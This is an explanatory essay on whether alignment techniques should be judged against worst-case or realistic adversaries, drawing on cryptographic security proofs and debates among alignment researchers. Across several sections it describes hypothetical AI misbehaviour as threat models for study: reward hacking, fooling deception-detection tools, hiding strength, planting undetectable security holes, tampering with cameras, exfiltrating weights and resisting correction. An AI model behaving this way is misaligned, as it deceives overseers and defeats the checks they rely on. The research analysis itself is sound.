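# Worst-case and realistic adversaries as standards for judging alignment techniques

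## What an adversary model is, and how cryptography uses one

An alignment technique is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as its developers intend, or for detecting when it does not. Researchers disagree about how hostile an adversary they should assume when judging such a technique. Some want it to withstand the worst adversary they can conceive of, while others ask only that it withstand the adversaries it will probably meet. Cryptographers, who study how to keep messages secret and authentic in the presence of enemies, have argued over the same choice for decades. Their arguments start from an adversary model, which is a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources.

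*Positive Alignment* (2026) lists several alignment techniques: filters and trained refusals, training on human preferences, Constitutional AI, and formal verification. The best-known way to train on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those rankings, and they then adjust the first model until the second gives its answers high scores. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and developers train on the results. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a model's behaviour has some property.

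### What can defeat a technique

The obvious threat is an outside attacker. A user may word a request to get the model to comply when it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak), or a third party may plant instructions in a web page that the model will read (a prompt injection). Attackers with more access may be able to remove the model's safety training. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) concludes that they can do this at minimal cost, whichever alignment method the developers used.

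The AI model itself may also work against the technique. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias left by training. Their example is a system that confidently gives wrong answers that pass human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong. For such cases, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions.

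Lastly, the training process may select bad behaviour without anyone intending it. *Positive Alignment* notes that even if developers specify the right objective, the model may learn a different one that merely correlates with it during training. A related failure is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it steadily pushes the model to exploit any gap between the score and the intention. Ordinary accidents lack that pressure. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line without knowing that it needs maintenance. They expect standard testing to deal with most such mistakes.

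A technique can do well against one of these threats and badly against another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a system that reliably follows human instructions, as many alignment techniques intend, and is therefore useful to a person who gives it harmful ones. The threats can also combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to somewhere outside the developer's control. We therefore have to specify an adversary before we can say whether a technique is safe.

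### Worst-case, average-case and realistic standards

A shopkeeper could test the lock on her door in three ways. She could estimate how many of the thousand people who walk past each day would get in if they tried the handle. Almost any lock passes this average-case test. She could instead find out how the local burglars work. If they carry crowbars and give up after two minutes, a lock that holds against a crowbar for that long meets a realistic-adversary standard. Or she could ask whether any locksmith, given the lock's drawings and a week in a workshop, could open it by any method. If none could, the lock meets a worst-case standard.

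The average-case test is weak because attackers do not turn up at random. A lock that stops 999 of a thousand passers-by scores well on average, but the shop can still be robbed if the other one is a dishonest locksmith. Published success rates for attacks on AI systems have the same limitation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that prompt injections succeeded less often over time, but this improvement applies to a real attacker only to the extent that the attacker chooses from a mix of attacks similar to those tested.

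The worst-case standard is difficult to apply because one excellent locksmith's failure to open a lock is evidence only about her. The standard covers every locksmith, including those with tricks nobody has thought of yet, so meeting it requires an argument about the lock itself. The standard also has to limit the locksmiths, for example to a week in a workshop, because very few locks would withstand an attacker with no limits.

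Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) examines what secrecy requires when the enemy has unlimited time and labour. Shannon defined a cipher as perfectly secret if intercepting an encrypted message doesn't change the enemy's estimates of what it might contain. This is possible, but it requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages, so two people who want to exchange a lot of text must first share a lot of key. Ciphers that use less key fail this test quickly. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to single out one solution. Most modern cryptography assumes that the attacker may use any method but only a feasible amount of computation, which is a worst-case assumption about the attacker's ingenuity and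 a more realistic one about their computing power.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers adopted pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge early on. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which requires that the system cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

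Shannon adopted the same assumption. He answered the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face by counting that uncertainty as part of the key. Concealing which of three ciphers is in use then adds only as much protection as a key with three possible values. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designs leak, so the worst-case and realistic standards agree in the long run. Shah and colleagues similarly propose giving the people who test their AI safeguards full knowledge of them, partly to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might invest.

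Koblitz and Menezes observe in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that cryptography is an unusual branch of applied mathematics because it deals with clever and malicious opponents, while other branches deal with nature. Alignment researchers turned to cryptography for this reason. An early example is *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, used a cryptographic proof from 1979 to explain how much confidence mathematics could add to claims about AI.

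### The security game

Cryptographers express an adversary model mathematically as a game. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) describes a game between an adversary and a challenger, which represents the honest users. Both are procedures that may make random choices, so every outcome of the game has a probability.

In public-key encryption, for example, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The challenger generates both keys and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary picks any two messages. The challenger tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt and returns the result, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Letting the adversary choose the messages deliberately gives it an advantage, so that the designer doesn't have to predict which messages people will send or which facts about them will matter.

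Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the distance from one half and call it the adversary's advantage:

advantage = | Pr[guess is correct] − 1/2 |

An adversary who guesses right three times in four has an advantage of 1/4. The scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined relative to a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in that parameter. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial in the parameter, it is smaller than one divided by that polynomial once the parameter is large enough.

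A claim about every efficient adversary is hard to establish because nobody can list them all, let alone test them. Cryptographers therefore rely on a hardness assumption and a security reduction. A hardness assumption is the unproved belief that a certain problem cannot be solved with feasible effort. A security reduction is a proof that anyone who wins the game could also solve that problem.

### Rabin's scheme

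Michael Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, gave a reduction short enough to follow in full. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, publishes their product n, and keeps p and q private. In its simplest form, the public function squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by n. (Rabin's own version computes x(x + b) for a published number b, and completing the square turns one form into the other.)

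Anyone can square a number and take the remainder, but the owner can also easily recover a square root from the remainder by finding roots for p and q separately and combining them. To sign a message, the owner adds a random suffix, uses a public compressing function to scramble the result into a number, and looks for a square root of that number. Only about one number in four has a root, so the owner may need to try several suffixes. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it, but a forger would have to find roots without knowing p and q.

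Rabin proved that such a forger could also factor n. Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77. Four numbers leave the remainder 15 when squared: 13, 20, 57 and 64. Now imagine a machine that finds one square root of any number that has one, by some method nobody understands. To factor 77 with its help:

1. Pick a number at random, say 20, and keep it secret.
2. Square it, which gives 15, and feed 15 to the machine.
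3. Subtract the machine's answer from 20 and look for a factor that the difference shares with 77.

If the machine returns 13, the difference is 7, which divides 77. If it returns 64, the difference is −44, which shares the factor 11 with 77. The answers 20 and 57 are useless, and one starts again with a new number. All four roots square to 15 modulo 77, so the machine's answer cannot depend on which one was chosen. Each attempt therefore works with probability 1/2, and it takes two attempts on average. In general, if the machine takes F(n) steps to find a root, Rabin's method factors n in an expected 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps.

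He then considered a weaker machine that succeeds on only one number in a thousand. One can still factor n by trying more numbers, which takes about 2,000F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. So if factoring n is infeasible, forging even a thousandth of all signatures under that key is infeasible too.

This second theorem matters because "worst-case" has another meaning in computer science. A problem is hard in the worst case if some instances of it are hard, even if many others are easy. Rabin warned that other functions might be hard to invert in the worst case, or even on average, and still be easy to invert one time in a hundred. A criminal could search by computer for payment instructions that fall within that easy hundredth. A defender needs nearly every instance to be hard to solve by any feasible method.

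### What the proof does and does not establish

Rabin's argument is strong because it assumes nothing about how the machine works, so it covers even methods that no one has invented. The older RSA scheme of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman also depends on a product of two primes, and anyone who factors the product can break the scheme. Rabin pointed out that there might also be a way to break RSA without factoring, a possibility he ruled out for his own function.

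He did not prove that factoring is hard. In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Ivan Damgård prefers the term "security reduction" to "provable security" because the proof ties the system to a problem that is only assumed to be hard. Damgård adds that the quality of the reduction also matters, since a reduction may multiply the effort involved, as the factor of 2,000 does above.

The theorem is also limited to its adversary model, in which the forger has only the public key. According to MIRI, Ron Rivest soon noticed that the scheme would be much easier to break for an adversary who could trick a user into decrypting a text of the adversary's choosing. The reduction turns any source of square roots into a way to factor n, and the owner of the key is such a source. The adversary squares a secret number, gets the owner to "decrypt" the result, and carries out the subtraction.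 Plain decryption has no protection against this attack, but Rabin's signing procedure resists it because the random suffix and the scrambling prevent an outsider from effectively controlling which number the owner takes a root of.

An adversary can also always win Shoup's game against the simple scheme. Squaring the same message always gives the same result, so the adversary squares both candidate messages and sees which result matches the ciphertext. This is consistent with Rabin's theorem, which concerns finding a root without being given candidates. To be secure in Shoup's game, a scheme must use fresh randomness for each encryption. ElGamal encryption, for example, multiplies each message by a new mask. If the mask were perfectly random, the ciphertext would contain no information about which message the challenger chose. Shoup proves that an adversary's advantage against the real scheme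 equals some efficient algorithm's advantage in telling real masks from random ones, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

Koblitz and Menezes, who have spent years criticising such proofs, divide them into four components. Rabin's scheme has something to put under each:

1. **Protocol description**: a precise account of every phase, including how users choose parameters, generate keys and verify what they receive. Rabin specifies the primes, the public numbers, the suffix and the check.
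2. **Definitions**: the adversary's goal, its ways of interacting with the system, and its computing power. Rabin's adversary has the public key and wants a root.
3. **Assumptions**: here, that factoring n is infeasible.
4. **Proof**: the demonstration that if the adversary succeeds, one of the assumptions must be false.

They add a fifth step, interpretation, which means telling the practitioner exactly what the theorem guarantees. "Rabin's scheme is secure" claims too much, because the theorem shows only that anyone who can find roots from the public key alone can factor n. Each step can go wrong in practice, and Koblitz and Menezes think the word "proof" makes this worse because outsiders take it to mean certainty and stop asking questions, so they prefer "argument".

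Damgård accepts nearly all of the same limits but still wants designers to aim for reductions from the start. In his experience, design errors usually let attackers break a scheme without solving the underlying hard problem. A reduction rules out such attacks within its model, even when it is too loose to help with choosing key sizes. Koblitz and Menezes partly agree, saying that a proof that excludes some kinds of attack lets testers concentrate on the others.

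For AI systems, the second component, the adversary's goal, is likely to be the main difficulty. Rabin could define that goal in one line: finding a square root. MIRI judged "friendly" AI behaviour much harder to specify than the security of a cipher. Without that specification, no one can prove that a system is friendly.

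## Deciding whether anything is working against the technique

Anyone judging an alignment technique has to decide whether an adversary exists before specifying its goal. Every technique has flaws, but many of them matter only if something is searching for them.

### Bad luck and search

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with software that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them might make the software misbehave. If it received a billion random inputs per second over a period as long as the age of the universe, it would receive about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs, and the chance that any of them was bad would be less than 1 in 10²²⁷³. But an attacker who understands the software might find a bad input in an afternoon.

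Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's hostility matters less than the optimisation, meaning a search through many options for those that do best on some measure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers, which is the human equivalent of reward hacking. The student has nothing against the teacher, but looking for the easiest way to get marks leads to a method that earns them without learning.

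Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes facing something that optimises against you from picking from a set that happens to contain mostly bad things. Suppose a misaligned model has ten ways to cause harm and its developers block nine. If it chose at random, they would stop it nine times in ten, but a model that knows about the defences will use the tenth. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares this to a prison where inmates work in the offices and, if the guards start watching office block 17, dig their tunnel in block 18.

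Training is different. Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that improve the model's score and isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model. Shlegeris reasons that if half of the models it might find are aligned, the developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, and if one in ten thousand is a misaligned model that would pass every test, they have a one in ten thousand chance of getting that. So one should judge a defence against a misaligned model that is already running by whether any gap exists, and a training method by how common the bad results are. Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often confuse the two, and he caught himself doing it.

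### Six replies to "that is far-fetched"

Suppose a company uses an AI model to write software and has ten people review the code. A critic worries that the model could spread a security hole across three files that each look harmless alone. The company answers that this is far-fetched. Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming the worst, and the critic's reply should depend on which one she is relying on.

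If she thinks the model is working against the reviewers, she can agree that very few programs contain such a hole but point out that the model is looking for one. To reassure her, the company would have to show that the model isn't looking, that no such hole exists, or that the model could not find one.

Alternatively, she may think that most models that training could produce would write such code, even though nothing selects for it. Then she should deny that her scenario is far-fetched, and the two sides should argue about how common such models are. Shlegeris's example is a claim by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one.

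The critic may also want a solution that works in general. The cryptographers who invented public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They didn't believe this was usually true, but a method that protects messages from constant eavesdropping also protects them from occasional eavesdropping. If they had found no such method, they would have learned that they had to keep eavesdroppers away by other means. The critic can similarly admit that her scenario is unlikely and still ask for a review process that would catch it. Paul Christiano works on alignment this way, rejecting a technique once he can describe a plausible case in which it fails.

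However, some worst-case problems in machine learning are too general to have a solution, because no learning method can guarantee accurate predictions without some assumption about how new data will resemble old data. A more modest goal, such as never deliberately harming anyone, might still be achievable in the worst case.

Another of Shlegeris's reasons is that many small risks add up. He doubts that a terrorist will join the people who label a developer's training data and corrupt the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So a critic can agree that her scenario will probably never happen and still want the developer to prevent it.

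Shlegeris also mentions the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to go better than similar projects usually do. He doesn't suggest a reply for this case, but the critic could ask how often the company's past reviews missed problems that someone had called far-fetched.

His remaining reason is that effort may achieve more in bad scenarios than in good ones. A critic who gives this reason agrees that her scenario is surprisingly bad and says her work will make the most difference there.

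Mary Phuong, another researcher, suggested to Shlegeris that some of these are reasons to expect a bad outcome and others are reasons to work on cases where the outcome is bad. The company's review process is probably unsafe if the model is working against the reviewers, or if training usually produces bad models. But if the critic only wants a more general solution, or a good use of her time, the process may be adequate for now, and her scenario is a reason for more research.

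### Where effort makes the most difference

Shlegeris's argument about effort assumes that the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of the difference between the progress that researchers have made, a, and the difficulty of the problem, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), measures how much a small amount of extra progress raises the chance of success. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same progress helps about 25 times as much in the middle as near either end.

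Yudkowsky used the same curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his first dialogue. In it, a security expert declines to advise a careless company because the odds against it are a million to one. Her advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The table shows the effect of a fivefold improvement from other starting odds.

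| Chance of success before | p(1 − p) | Chance after odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.8% | 0.8 |

By this reasoning, a researcher who thinks success is very likely should work on scenarios worse than she expects, where the outcome is still in doubt, and one who thinks failure is almost certain should work on scenarios better than she expects.

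The probability of each scenario matters too. Suppose a researcher assigns a 90% probability to an easy scenario, in which the chance of success is 99%, and 10% to a hard one, in which it is 50%. A small unit of progress that helps only in the easy scenario is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009. The same unit in the hard scenario is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, nearly three times as much. If she assigned the hard scenario less than about a 4% probability, progress on the easy one would be worth more.

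The argument therefore gives little support to a worst-case standard, because success in the very worst scenarios is so unlikely that effort achieves almost nothing, as in the first row of the table. It supports focusing on moderately hard scenarios that might really happen. The logistic curve is also only an assumption, and it leaves out how many other people are already working on a scenario and whether work on one scenario helps in others.

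### The security mindset

Yudkowsky thinks alignment requires what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, which Yudkowsky divides into an easier and a harder part. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block them. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the file of users' passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key. She could then encrypt that key, hide the second key somewhere else, and so on up to seven keys. But the keys don't protect the file independently, because an attacker who has obtained the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk.

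Removing assumptions is the harder part. The programmer can store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the passwords are hard to guess, a thief gains little from the file, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

People often make such assumptions without noticing. Some companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control, because they assumed replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received misdirected mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

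Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power very quickly, he answered that its safety shouldn't depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement and pause if it exceeds a set limit, until a programmer has checked it. More generally, he thinks developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded.

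A pause is a fairly easy precaution, but removing assumptions often takes a lot of time. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security expert expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time of a novel project, whichever is less. Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's safety approach, agrees it would be better not to rely on such assumptions, but doubts that developers have enough time to avoid them all.

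*Extreme Security* objects that a threat model should describe a particular attacker. "Password" is a bad password because attackers are likely to try it, but it would be an excellent one if some quirk of psychology guaranteed that no attacker would think of it. When defences are burdensome and attackers are predictable, professionals plan for the attackers they expect. For example, high-frequency traders sometimes leave an exploitable bug in place to save a millisecond.

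The essay argues that alignment researchers ignore this. When someone proposes a tool for reading an AI's goals, a critic supposes that the AI has already modified itself to deceive the tool. When someone proposes using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, the critic supposes that an AI has been hiding its strength. In both cases, the critic assumes exactly the kind of AI that would defeat the proposal. *Extreme Security* acknowledges that the possibility of such an AI makes a proposal risky, but argues that anyone who says the proposal will fail should show that training is likely to produce one.

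This is a fair demand when the critic is making a prediction. But the essay admits that arguments about which AIs training will produce are fragile, since nobody knows how developers will build the most advanced systems. A comment below it explains how developers could end up with a kind of mind that seemed unlikely at first. Suppose they generate 10,000 candidate models and keep one that passes their checks. If 10 candidates are aligned and 100 are misaligned in ways that fool every check, then 91% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 1,000 are aligned, the figure falls to 9%. Nobody in this example is plotting against the developers, so the result depends only on the ratio of aligned models to misaligned ones that fool the checks.

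### Is training adversarial?

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) argues that aligned models are less rare than Yudkowsky thinks. Yudkowsky pictures a vast space of possible minds, with humans occupying a tiny part of it. Pope replies that developers choose from a much smaller region, because they use similar learning methods and train largely on human writing. As evidence, he cites researchers who trained an image classifier while adjusting only 40 parameters, in a network with nearly 30 million. This suggests that similar training produces similar models, but it doesn't show whether those models are aligned.

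Pope also denies that training is like computer security, where a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt. Gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that produces an aligned AI 99% of the time will continue to do so. Users do attack deployed models, but Pope points out that the ChatGPT of 2023 did not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He adds that enough pain or starvation could make any human behave badly, yet we still call people good if they try to avoid such situations.

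Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but says that this possible future AI cannot interfere with alignment research today. The concession matters because, as Shah explains in a reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a failure that starts as bad luck may create an AI that then resists correction. Developers would therefore need a very low failure rate even if nothing opposed them at the start. Pope's hypothetical method, which works 99% of the time, may not be reliable enough, because over 69 independent uses it would have about an even chance of failing at least once.

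*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training is adversarial from the start, even without an enemy. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that their data teach only good behaviour. If an assumption is false, a more capable learner is more likely to discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off with a less capable learner, but training is meant to make it more capable, and the essay treats this conflict as adversarial. *Where does adversarial pressure come from*, a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of developers who delete something dangerous from the training data but leave a gap from which a clever enough system could work out what is missing.

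The longer essay also describes an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Selection produced these results even though nothing was trying to thwart Wade.

The general argument doesn't show that anything is working against the technique, because greater capability may make a mistake more harmful even when nothing is searching for mistakes. The owner of a car with bad brakes would be better off with a weaker engine, but the engine isn't looking for flaws in the brakes. A commenter on the essay similarly notes that a false assumption about a nuclear reactor can be dangerous even though the reactor understands nothing.

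One of the essay's examples does involve such a search. Developers reward an AI programmer for good performance and penalise it for security holes they can detect. Sooner or later it writes a program with a hole they can't detect, and they give it full marks. Training then strengthens the habit of writing undetectable holes, because the reward favours behaviour that gets past the check.

### Avoiding an adversary by design

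Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that some designs create an adversary unnecessarily. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. A son who cares only about her ratings will exploit her errors. If a crush on the gym teacher makes her overrate time spent near him, the boy will spend more time near the teacher. If the boy becomes clever enough, he may work out that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would get him a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A son who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for flaws in her judgement.

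According to Turner, a search for the highest rating is also a search for the largest error in the rating. If many plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve, the top-rated plan is overrated on average by about 1.5 standard deviations when there are ten plans, 3.2 when there are a thousand, and 4.9 when there are a million. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a rater that can withstand an AI whose only aim is high ratings. He therefore wants developers to give an AI the goal itself. They may still use ratings to train it, as long as it doesn't come to care about the ratings.

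Developers would have difficulty knowing whether they have succeeded. By Turner's own account, the two sons behave alike at first and diverge only as they grow cleverer, so the mother cannot tell from good behaviour which son she has. Developers would need other evidence, which could come from understanding how training forms goals or from examining those goals inside the model.

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary, as his rule about dangerous searches implies. Pope acknowledges this and says the two disagree about how hard an adversary is to avoid. If Pope and Turner are right, developers can mostly judge training methods by how often those methods fail. But developers still need to plan for an adversary in case a method has failed without their noticing.

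### Finding where the pressure is

Developers can ask separately, for each part of a system, whether anything is working against it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helpers", components that help to train or oversee a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system has situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). It is less likely to do so if it is trained toward a goal that is largely independent of the helper's output.

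Suppose developers have a tool that inspects a model's internal workings for signs of deception. If they only read its reports, training doesn't favour models that fool it. If they add its verdict to the training score, gradient descent will favour any change that makes the tool report less deception, including one that merely hides the deception. If they keep the tool out of training but discard every model that fails and start again, each new attempt increases the chance that they get a model that passes by fooling the tool.

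A situationally aware model may work against the tool even if the developers have kept the tool out of training. Whether the model succeeds depends partly on its abilities and the computing power it has to develop an exploit, so a tool that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor.

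## Requiring that no plausible failure can be found

Developers often cannot tell whether anything is working against a technique, so Paul Christiano looks for techniques that would succeed either way. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2021, he described a method for avoiding what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether ordinary training causes such misalignment depends on what neural networks learn and how that changes as the networks grow. Researchers understand both questions poorly, so Christiano wants a training method that avoids egregious misalignment whatever the answers are.

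### Proposals and failure stories

Christiano proposes a training algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive, meaning so much costlier or weaker than other AI that developers wouldn't use it. If he finds such a story, he revises or replaces the algorithm and tries again. The story doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be consistent with everything he knows about the world.

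A commenter noted that some programming tools work the same way. The goal is a proposal that is safe in every plausible world. Because nobody can check every world at once, researchers keep a short list of difficult worlds, look for a proposal that is safe in all of them, and then look for a new world where that proposal fails. They add that world to the list and start the search again.

Christiano begins with human feedback. In his version, an AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for the plan with the best predicted rating.

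Suppose the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans might let it gain influence in ways that no rater could notice, and it could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than any real one, so the search would favour a plan that produces the fake.

Christiano adds detail to see whether such a story holds together. For example, an AI designing a computing cluster might change configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thinks this kind of failure will probably happen eventually, but is far from certain. He rejects human feedback as a worst-case solution because he sees no contradiction in the story.

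Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which might point out consequences of a plan that the raters missed. Developers use the assisted raters to train a better system, which can supply better assistants, and repeat. In Christiano's story of how this fails, an AI has learned a detailed model of the world from a vast number of videos. The model also predicts things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Gradient descent found the model through a search too complex to break into pieces that the assistants could handle, so the assistants cannot tell the raters what it implies about events off-screen. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, but if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers off-screen tamper with the cameras, and the raters will approve it.

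In imitative generalisation, developers search only among models of the world that people can understand, perhaps with assistants' help, and choose one that people find plausible and can use to predict the videos. People could then use the same model to work out whether a plan involves tampering with a camera.

Christiano's objection to this uses a more exotic case, an AI that represents the world only as atoms and can read the video data straight off the simulated atoms. For people to predict as well as the AI, their model must include all the atomic facts. Adding any other fact, such as which atoms make up a person, makes the model more complicated, and therefore less plausible at the outset, without improving its predictions. The search would then leave out the facts that people need.

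Christiano found this story inconsistent, because a computer cannot simulate in atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself. But the problem returned when he made the story more realistic. The AI could use concepts simpler than human ones, or just alien, and people would still have no translation for them. He concluded that imitative generalisation needed improving or replacing.

When every algorithm seems to fail, Christiano reexamines the stories and may add an assumption that rules some of them out. One such assumption, which he calls strategy-stealing, is that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence. If he still has no new ideas, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count such an argument as a second kind of success, because it would identify the cases that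 make the problem hard.

### Why a harder standard might be easier to use

Christiano admits that his standard may be impossible to meet, but he thinks it makes research easier in some ways. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can study simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm must handle those too. They also don't need to predict what future AI will look like.

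Another commenter doubted most of this, arguing that showing an algorithm survives every plausible story presumably requires understanding its behaviour after all, and that a solution to a simple case may fail in a complicated one. Christiano answered that existing proposals fail so early that researchers can make quick progress for a long time before this matters. His standard is also only that he cannot think of a failure, which is weaker than saying that none exists. Meeting it is evidence mainly about the person who looked for a failure. Christiano says that when researchers can no longer find failure stories, they should try to explain why.

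In 2021, he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he could not tell a plausible story of failure. He put the chance that the task is possible at about 50%, but warned that this estimate rested largely on intuition. One intuition is that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there is none. Another is that someone whose program starts looking for ingenious ways to kill them has made an avoidable mistake.

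Critics replied that egregious misalignment may happen by default. One commenter observed that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet real bridges rarely do. Another answered that this comparison depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody could do the equivalent for advanced AI. So even if egregious misalignment is avoidable, it may be that nobody knows how to avoid it.

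Christiano doesn't expect theory to be enough. He thinks that even with a very good algorithm on paper, the practical work would exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude, and he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. He also sees about an even chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, in which case only empirical work would matter.

### What counts as plausible

A commenter on Christiano's method distinguished five standards that researchers might apply to an alignment technique.

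| Standard | When the researchers are satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | They can tell a story about how the technique works. |
| Typical-case | They have searched hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. |
| Worst-case | They have searched hard and can't think of a plausible failure. |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have searched hard and can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible. |
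| Security mindset | They also have a written argument that the technique won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. |

The commenter expected many AI companies to use the naive standard and the more careful ones to use the typical-case standard. Yudkowsky's terms for the last two standards have slightly different meanings here, since he used "ordinary paranoia" to mean blocking the attacks one can imagine.

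The commenter then asked what "plausible" means, since Christiano's standard turns into ordinary paranoia if almost any story counts, and into the typical-case standard if few do. Christiano replied that the line doesn't need to be sharp. As algorithms improve, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until everyone can see that it won't happen. He regards the written argument as a later stopping point in the same process.

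This answer works only if people can agree on which failures are more plausible, and Rohin Shah found that hard. His basic worry about any training method is that developers cannot fully control which patterns of thought a model learns or how those patterns work in new circumstances. He could raise this objection to every proposal, so he didn't see how Christiano decided when to move on.

Christiano said that he wants a story that ends badly. He might start from "the algorithm fails and everyone dies" and ask what kind of model the training produced. The model has to do well in training and still kill people later. He then tries to refute the story, perhaps by showing that training would more readily have produced a harmless model. If he can't refute it after a limited number of attempts, he accepts it as plausible. Shah agreed that they had no real dispute, but said the method relied on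 judgement that he could not reproduce.

Christiano compares this stage to the beginning of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Those stories only gradually became precise definitions like the security game that Shoup describes. Alignment may not develop the same way, because nobody can specify a whole world as exactly as a game.

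Another commenter asked Christiano why he wasn't more pessimistic, given that attackers have broken cryptographic systems with security proofs. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that people leave systems open to them mainly because security isn't their priority. He acknowledged that he might change his mind if he worked through cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways. He also suspected that the comparison is imperfect, because alignment is mostly about not creating an adversary.

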